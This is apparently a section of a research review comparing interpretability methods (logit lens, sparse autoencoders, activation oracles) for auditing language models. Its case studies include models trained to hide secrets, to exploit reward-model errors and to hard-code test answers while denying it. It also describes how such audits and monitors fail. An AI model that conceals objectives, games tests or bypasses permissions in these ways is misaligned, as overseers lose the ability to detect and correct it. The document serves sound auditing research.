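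$$W_U\,x = \sum_i f_i\,W_U\,d_i + W_U\,b_{dec} + W_U\,\epsilon(x)$$

The logit lens decodes the sum of all the features' contributions and the error term, which the SAE's features don't explain. But it can hide a weak component. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the logit of "gold", and other features add 3 or more to the logits of a hundred other words. "Gold" would then be missing from the lens's top hundred, although it could still be the top token for the feature that promotes it.

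The logit lens has three other limits. It produces a list of single tokens, so a concept such as "the user is probably lying" can appear only through loosely related words. Its results for early layers are often unreadable, because activations there are not yet in the form that the output matrix decodes. The list is also biased towards words that could come next, because the model uses each position to predict the next token, and these words may differ from what the activation represents about the current word.

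A word near the top of the list may also have no effect on the output, because later layers can remove or ignore it. Like a feature's activation, a logit lens reading therefore doesn't establish what drives the output.

### Guessing a secret word

Researchers have compared the logit lens with SAEs on models trained to keep a secret, because they know the secret and can check the answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to play a version of the board game Taboo. Each copy gave hints about one secret word but never wrote it. The word did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to infer it from example hints.

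For the logit lens, the researchers averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the model's reply and discarded the words the model had written. For the SAE, they took the features with the highest average activation and used a table to translate them into words. As a baseline, they had another language model, Gemma 3 12B, guess from the hints alone. Each method used ten replies from each of the 20 models.

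| Method | Models whose secret it found at least once | Correct guesses over all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Another model reads the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 12.0% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35.0% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% | 35.0% |

Reading the transcript worked best, even though the other methods had access to the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues caution that this is unlikely to hold for a model that conceals its objective, since a Taboo model's hints are meant to give its secret away. They also suggest that the logit lens did better than the SAE because the logit lens is well suited to one-word secrets.

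The study shows how much the layer and position matter. For a model whose secret was "smile", the word's probability peaked around layers 30 to 37 of 42 and was often highest at predictable words such as "a" or "the". The researchers connect this to evidence that such tokens carry a lot of information about the context. The bias towards the next word may also contribute, since a noun like "smile" could naturally follow "a".

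### Three kinds of secret

In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues published the larger comparison for which they adapted the TF-IDF score to features. It used three kinds of model organism:

- *Secret word*: versions of Gemma-2-9B that play Taboo, with the secret "gold", "moon" or "flag".
- *Encoded instruction*: a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows an instruction written in base64 in the prompt, such as one to answer very briefly, but refuses to reveal what it says.
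- *User's gender*: versions of Gemma-2-9B that give advice suited to a man or to a woman but deny knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model, the auditor, read one transcript and the output of one method, and guessed the secret. The researchers chose weak auditors to imitate supervising a model more capable than any available checker. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and the researchers chose the layer and token positions to suit each secret. For the user's gender, for example, they used the first-person pronouns in the prompt. An investigator who does not know what a model is hiding would lack this help.

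The logit lens gave the auditor its most probable tokens. Token similarity gave the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the activation, without applying the final normalisation or the output matrix. The SAE gave either the descriptions of the features with the highest TF-IDF scores or the tokens most similar to those features' directions.

The first test used ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice about posture. The table gives the results, with a control in brackets. The control used transcripts from the model with the secret, but internal information from the original model, which had no secret. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the encoded instruction, where the figure is GPT-4's rating of how similar the best of five guesses was to the real instruction. Random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time.

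| Auditor sees | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| and logit lens | 84.0 (19.4) | 18.5 (13.3) | 68.2 (51.5) |
| and token similarity | 85.1 (29.9) | 48.8 (27.4) | 55.7 (49.3) |
| and SAE tokens | 84.7 (8.9) | 35.0 (14.2) | 57.6 (42.4) |
| and SAE descriptions | 62.4 (19.0) | 19.9 (6.0) | 85.4 (50.0) |

Three of the methods doubled the auditor's success at finding the secret word. This is consistent with the May study, where the logit lens did worse than a reader of the hints. The researchers in May took the lens's top tokens as its guesses, while the auditor in October could compare a hundred tokens with the hints and choose the one that fitted.

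The control shows how much irrelevant information can hurt the auditor's performance. With SAE tokens from the original model, the auditor's success on the secret word fell from 42.1% to 8.9%. These tokens came from real features ranked in the same way, but were unrelated to the secret. A stronger auditor might have ignored them, but a person reading a list of plausible features could be misled too. For the encoded instruction, token similarity helped slightly even in the control, because the original Llama can already decode some base64.

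The encoded instruction also shows the logit lens's bias towards the next word. The researchers read the activations at the base64 characters, and token similarity returned "demonstrate" at the characters that complete that word. The logit lens lowered the auditor's score, probably because text at these positions would naturally continue with more base64.

### Tokens and descriptions

Cywiński and colleagues conclude that tokens helped the auditor more than descriptions. One example shows why this was so for the secret word. The researchers sent the request "Clue me in" to a model whose secret was "gold" and took the features active just before its reply. The table shows three of them.

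| Description | Most similar tokens |
|---|---|
| References to valuable materials, particularly gold | gold, Gold, GOLD |
| Terms related to yellow fever and associated viruses | yellow, Yellow, YELLOW |
| References to transformation or change in the context of science | alchemy, alchemist |

The auditor needed one exact word, and the tokens contained it. The tokens also helped where the labels were poor. "Alchemy" is a much better clue to gold than "transformation or change", and the description about yellow fever would have suggested medicine. The model's reply went on to mention alchemists, so the alchemy feature was active before the model wrote the word.

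Descriptions did far better than tokens for the user's gender, however, with 85.4% against 57.6%. One likely reason is that male and female words have similar vectors, so the token lists often contained both. In the male models, token similarity frequently ranked female words above male ones. Gender may also have been easier to identify from descriptions because the auditor only had to choose between two answers, without needing an exact word. The comparison with the logit lens is less fair, since the auditor first filtered the SAE features for those related to gender but had no such step for the lens.

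So the general conclusion that tokens are better holds for two of the three secrets. An investigator can easily look at both tokens and features, since finding a feature's nearest tokens takes one multiplication and no further labelling.

### Refusals and biased training

The second test used prompts that demanded the secret outright. The model usually refused, so the transcript rarely contained any clue.

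| Auditor sees | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| and logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| and token similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| and SAE tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| and SAE descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |

Every method almost completely failed on the secret word. A model can write "I can't reveal that" without representing "gold", so the activations during a refusal may not contain the word for any method to find. Finding no trace of a secret during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. A prompt that the model can answer well only by using the secret, such as a request for a good hint, is a better test.

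Refusals did not hide the other two secrets. The encoded instruction was in the prompt, so the model processed it whether or not it then refused. Results for the user's gender were also about as good as on ordinary requests, probably because the researchers looked at first-person pronouns, which came before the refusal. For both secrets, techniques that used only prompts and replies scored even higher, above 90.

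An earlier draft of the October paper reported much better results for the secret word, but the researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to their secrets. If every training example concerns gold, a model can improve by making "gold" slightly more prominent on all inputs, and any method that reads activations will find it there. Cywiński and colleagues found that training only on such data made the methods unrealistically effective, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat. The May study does not mention adding any, so its logit lens and SAE results may also be too high.

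### Comparison with simple classifiers

Unlike the secret-keeping experiments, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) included gradient methods. It tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were descriptions of SAE features from Neuronpedia. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it and misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

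One of the simplest methods in the comparison is the difference in means. It averages the activations $h$ over texts with the concept and over texts without it, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The score of a new token is $h\cdot w$. The researchers used 144 labelled examples per concept for this method and the linear probe. They also scored most of the methods from 0 to 2 on how well each could steer the model to include the concept in its answers. The table gives averages over the four layers.

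| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Gradient × input | 0.246 | not tested |

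The SAE feature with the matching description scored only 0.695, even though the concepts came from the SAE's own feature descriptions, which should have given it an advantage. When Wu and colleagues instead chose whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, the score rose to 0.917. The SAE therefore usually had a feature that tracked the concept, but the automatic description had led to a different one. The researchers acknowledge that the low score is partly due to the descriptions, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

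Word counts did almost as well as the best-chosen feature without using the model's activations. This suggests the generated texts differed a good deal in vocabulary.

The results for the gradient methods are hard to interpret. An AUROC of 0.246 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so gradient × input carried information about the concept, but in the wrong direction. Ranking the texts in the opposite order would have given 0.754, better than the feature with the matching description. The way the researchers combined token scores may have contributed. The paper describes this step once as taking the maximum and once as taking the mean, and the choice matters when scores can be positive or negative. The researchers also applied the gradient methods to the output of a classifier trained on the activations, not to anything the language model wrote. The test is therefore weak evidence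 against using saliency to find which words influenced an answer.

The steering column shows the same pattern as the studies of ablation and steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They matched the features of Gemma-2-9B to tags that users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method,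 but still did worse than prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports the view that bad labels explain much of the SAEs' poor performance. But keeping only the best matches also favours concepts that the SAE represents well, whereas an investigator has to explain whatever behaviour she encounters. They tested only steering, so their reply doesn't change the comparison on concept detection.

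### What each method can add

Of these methods, only token saliency traces behaviour to particular words in the prompt, which an investigator can then edit. It could have identified the base64 string as the source of the encoded instruction, but not what the string meant. It would not have revealed the user's gender when the prompt was a question about posture, because the model had learned the gender in training and the prompt contained no clue to it.

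The logit lens needs no trained SAE or labels, and it can reveal a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. That makes it a sensible first step when the suspected content is a name, a place or another single word. It also decodes the part of the activation that the SAE leaves in its error term.

SAE features can represent concepts that have no single token. They also separate contributions that the logit lens adds together, so an investigator can remove one feature and leave the others in place. These advantages justify the extra work only if the SAE has a suitable feature and the investigator can establish what it represents.

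Reading the transcript takes the least work, and in the May study it beat every method that used activations. It is also the only one of the four methods that shows what the model did, so the others are useful only if they add information the transcript lacks. But on ordinary requests about the user's gender, the auditor was close to guessing with the transcript alone, and the SAE descriptions helped a great deal.

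None of the secret-keeping experiments tested whether the tokens or features they found had caused the model's answers. The auditor's success shows that the information was present and readable. An investigator can test a reading from the logit lens without an SAE, by taking the row of the output matrix for a word such as "gold", scaling it to a vector $u$ of length 1, and removing that direction from the activation:

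$$x' = x - (x\cdot u)\,u$$

If removing this direction makes the model hint at something else, and removing the directions of other words that ranked as highly does not, she has evidence that the model used this direction to write the hint.

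## Whether SAE tools help an investigator reach the right explanation

The researchers gave the auditor in the secret-keeping experiments a lot of help. Investigators usually have to decide for themselves which texts to run, which features to read and what those features imply about the model, and they can miss the right explanation even when every feature they read is accurate. Several studies have therefore given SAEs to people or AI agents and measured how often they reach the right answer.

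### An auditing game with four teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Haiku on documents that described them as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to give answers that reward models supposedly score highly.

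A team succeeded if it traced the model's odd behaviour to these errors and identified more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the errors. "Prefilling" means forcing the first words of the model's reply.

| Access | Route to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| Model, training data, SAEs | SAEs and prefilling, then an SAE feature | 31 |
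| Model, training data, no SAEs | Prefilling, then a keyword search | 10 |
| Conversations with the model only | None | Over 70 |

The fastest success came from a researcher who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." They read through the features most active on the final full stop and found one for reward-model errors after almost 200 features. The same feature ranked much higher on the word "behaviors".

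However, the time of 1.5 hours overstates the advantage of using SAEs. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs, and split it only after this researcher had solved the game before most of the others were awake. So 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest member of a larger group, and the rest of that group took longer than the team without SAEs.

Access to the training data probably mattered more than the SAEs. One in 10,000 pretraining documents concerned the invented errors, and all three successful teams found some of these documents. The successful team without SAEs studied the model only by sampling text from it, much as the unsuccessful team did, but could search the data for phrases that came up in the samples, such as "reward model". The SAEs also depended on the data, which the teams had used to train them and interpret their features.

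After the game, Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary semantic search could replace the quickest solution. They used a small, separate model to find training documents similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence, and the 20th closest was about the invented errors. This search did not use the audited model, so the feature may have been active simply because the sentence, like the documents, was about the behaviour of AI models.

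In other tests, SAEs did better than semantic search. When a transcript merely showed the model exploiting an error, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe, semantic search usually failed, but features for reward-model errors were still among the most active. The researchers also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn after 100 ordinary requests. Of the SAE's million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, few enough to read through, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. But the researchers knew the answer when they designed these tests, and an investigator who didn't might not have thought to look at that marker.

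The researchers also tried to find features that caused the odd behaviour by steering with each feature and measuring how the probability of the model's reply changed. Features for reward-model errors ranked highly only when the researchers steered strongly and ignored the sign of the effect. For some errors, strengthening these features made the reply that exploited the error less likely, and the researchers could not explain why.

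### A phrase that Tulu-3 learned from its training data

The second success also came from training data. Tulu-3 is an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on example conversations. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for habits it might have picked up by accident. They ran 10,000 of the conversations through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used its SAE to label the texts, without examining Tulu-3's own activations.

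For each prompt and each response, they recorded which features were active on at least one token. They then looked for prompt features and response features that occurred together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of conversations with each feature, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose a prompt feature appears in 10% of conversations, a response feature in 5%, and both in 4%. If they were independent, both would appear in 0.5%, so they occur together eight times as often as expected, and the score is $2.08/3.22 = 0.65$. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings.

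In one odd remaining pair, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) in the prompt correlated with a feature for "hope" in the response. Many answers to mathematics problems in the conversations contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", because the instructions used to generate those examples included a request for it. Jiang and colleagues had also asked a language model to find correlations in the same data, and it missed this one.

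They then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied five properties separately. Tulu-3 did use the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even in answers to programming questions of that kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it. This is good evidence about what triggers the sentence, but it comes from the new prompts. The SAE features only provided the idea of looking for "hope" in answers to mathematics problems.

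SAEs have a less certain advantage when the task is to describe how two models' answers differ. Jiang and colleagues compared an SAE-based method with language models that read pairs of answers and summarised the differences. The SAE-based method found larger differences and used between an eighth and half as many tokens. But Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved method based on language models did about as well as the SAE-based one, and typically described the differences in more abstract terms. The advantage of SAEs over having a language model read the answers may therefore depend on how well researchers set up that language model.

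### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The auditing game had only four teams, so it could not separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation many times with different tools.

They started with Llama 3.3 70B and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing programming tests by writing in the expected answers. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it only replies that revealed nothing or by using a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. This produced $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

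The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours. The run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the real one. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model under investigation.

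The SAE tool gave the agent a prepared list of features:

1. It ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and passed the layer 50 activations through an SAE trained on the original Llama.
2. At each token, it kept the 50 most active features.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded features for syntax and other low-level properties.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the features at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

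The agent could not choose the prompts. The tool ranked features by activity alone, without correcting for density or using gradients, and relied on existing labels. The last filter may also discard useful evidence, because a single revealing feature among 20 unrelated ones does not form a theme.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. The best tools had another language model write up to 100 varied inputs at once, ran them all on the model under investigation and returned the results, without reading activations. Success rose to 58.0% when the model under investigation had to continue plain text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when the tool prefilled its replies.

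The tools' effect depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained, without KTO, not to confess it, the five tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. A result from one kind of test model may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a tool is in general. Models instructed to deceive have also misled audits that used SAEs.

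SAEs clearly helped in one case, where a model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool returned features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

If the tool made no difference, an improvement at least this large would still occur about once in 130 comparisons, and the researchers had 56 models to pick an example from. Chance is still a poor explanation, because the features pointed to the right subject and the agent followed them. But other tools did better than SAEs even on this model. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It succeeded in 15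 with the tool that generated many prefilled replies, and in 15 with the one that generated many text continuations.

### Correct features and wrong hypotheses

A tool can return accurate evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, when agents investigated the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is closely related to the hidden behaviour. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not test whether the model wrote expected answers into its code.

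The feature is easy to interpret for someone who already knows the behaviour. Otherwise, it could equally suggest that the model is good at programming contests, was trained on many of them, or is biased towards code in general. To tell these apart, the agent would have had to give the model a programming problem it could not solve and inspect the code.

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quicker test, in which a language model that knew the hidden behaviour judged whether a tool's output pointed towards it. This test measures whether the evidence is present, but not whether an investigator who didn't already know the behaviour would pick it out from a long list or think of the right hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues also knew the hidden behaviour when they searched the sandbagging models' features for relevant labels after the auditing exercise.

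The agents also used their tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where they had the tool for continuing plain text, they never called it. Some tools distracted them from better ideas. For example, steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Irrelevant SAE tokens similarly distracted the auditor in the secret-keeping experiments.

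Part of the gap may come from the agent rather than the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent or an experienced person might have investigated the programming feature further. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers trained the hidden behaviours into the models used in the auditing game and AuditBench. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose without such training. They judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes.

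One of their examples is a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. If the names `max` and `min` caused the mistake, renaming them should prevent it.

The researchers' system, CHIVE, produced thousands of such cases and tested predictions about them:

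1. It sampled 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour and wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could use to detect it in a response.
3. An agent edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, sampled 30 new responses to each version and measured how often the behaviour occurred. With the parameters renamed to `a` and `b`, Gemma's mistake fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1.
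4. A judge checked whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation.
5. The researchers turned some of the edits into claims that a certain edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between.
6. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

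The false claims were plausible, since they came from ideas that the agent had thought worth testing. In the example, removing the surrounding code did not make Gemma's mistake less frequent, although that code might plausibly have confused the model. Gemma made the mistake in about 93% of responses when it was given the function alone, compared with 87% originally.

Some predictors could also use a tool up to five times. In each call to the SAE tool, the predictor chose up to 32 tokens and received the 15 most active features at each, with automatic descriptions from Neuronpedia, so it could see up to $5 \times 32 \times 15 = 2{,}400$ descriptions for one claim. The other two tools were an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. The table gives the AUROC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

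| Predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| and SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript alone, and SAE features made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The SAE score for Claude stayed within 0.005 of the transcript-only score when Karvonen and colleagues changed the number of calls or tokens. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning.

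### Why reading activations did not help

The tools did change the predictors' answers. SAE features reversed Claude's yes-or-no answer on 13% of the true claims and 8% of the false ones. About three quarters of these reversals changed the answer to "the edit has no effect", which is wrong for a true claim and right for a false one. These figures imply that accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on true claims and rose by about 3 on false ones. AUROC depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims, so it does not change if the predictor becomes equally doubtful about all of them.

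A deeper reason is that the claims are about cause and effect, while the tools describe which representations are present. In the `randomNum` example, a tool might report one representation of minimum and maximum values and another of a range of numbers. The predictor could infer both from the transcript, and can't learn from either whether renaming the parameters would change the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the natural-language autoencoder, whose output is easier to analyse than a list of features, reports causal connections. Its descriptions stated the connection for only three of the 479 true claims, where one existed. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to a prediction based on the transcript improved the AUROC by 0.001.

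In one case, the extra information from the autoencoder made the prediction worse. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's features suggested that Gemma was generating names of famous streamers, which seemed plausible because xQc is one. The predictor therefore lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default setting would affect the behaviour, but the change eliminated it.

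This may also explain why such tools do better on models with planted secrets. If a model trained to hide the word "gold" represents gold when nothing in the transcript mentions it, the concept stands out. In CHIVE, the cause was usually something already in the prompt, and it was hard to tell which of the many visible things mattered.

The experiment tested only part of what an investigator can do with an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering or ablation, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. They also ranked features by activity, so we don't know whether features ranked by attribution would have helped. Activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, or they may contain it and current tools fail to extract it.

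The transcript was not a reliable guide to causes either. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B always picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of 14 shows, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Where an investigator can edit the prompt and sample again, doing so answers the question more directly than reading the transcript or features. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one or two dollars.

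### Using features to suggest hypotheses

Supporters of SAE tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which other methods can then test. The Tulu-3 case fits this description. But a suggestion is only useful if the investigator would not have thought of it without the tool.

Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model had already worked out a sum itself, so it reported the correct answer even though its calculator returned a wrong one. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The test covered only four cases, none of which used an SAE, but it is easy to repeat for SAE features. An investigator can ask a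 language model for likely causes before looking at any features, then check whether the features added a new one.

### Claims about a model's beliefs in system cards

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, and other AI developers use SAEs and similar tools in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how far their result applies to these reports and give two main reasons for caution.

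Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. System cards tend to discuss more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool the program that grades it. The model may represent such behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for a tool to detect. But the tools' failure on simple cases that researchers can check gives little reason to trust them on complicated cases that researchers can't check.

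Second, system cards often make claims about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, such as the claim that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Finding a representation of concealment, or of being tested, can be valuable in itself, but the researchers point out that claims about a model's beliefs usually imply a causal claim too. The claim about permissions is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it regarded this as forbidden. Investigators also often measure these representations after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive.

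Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. For causal claims, they recommend treating the readings only as suggestive and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They acknowledge that designing a change that isolates the supposed cause is often hard. They also note that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, and suggest that future ones separate those conclusions from what only the tool revealed.
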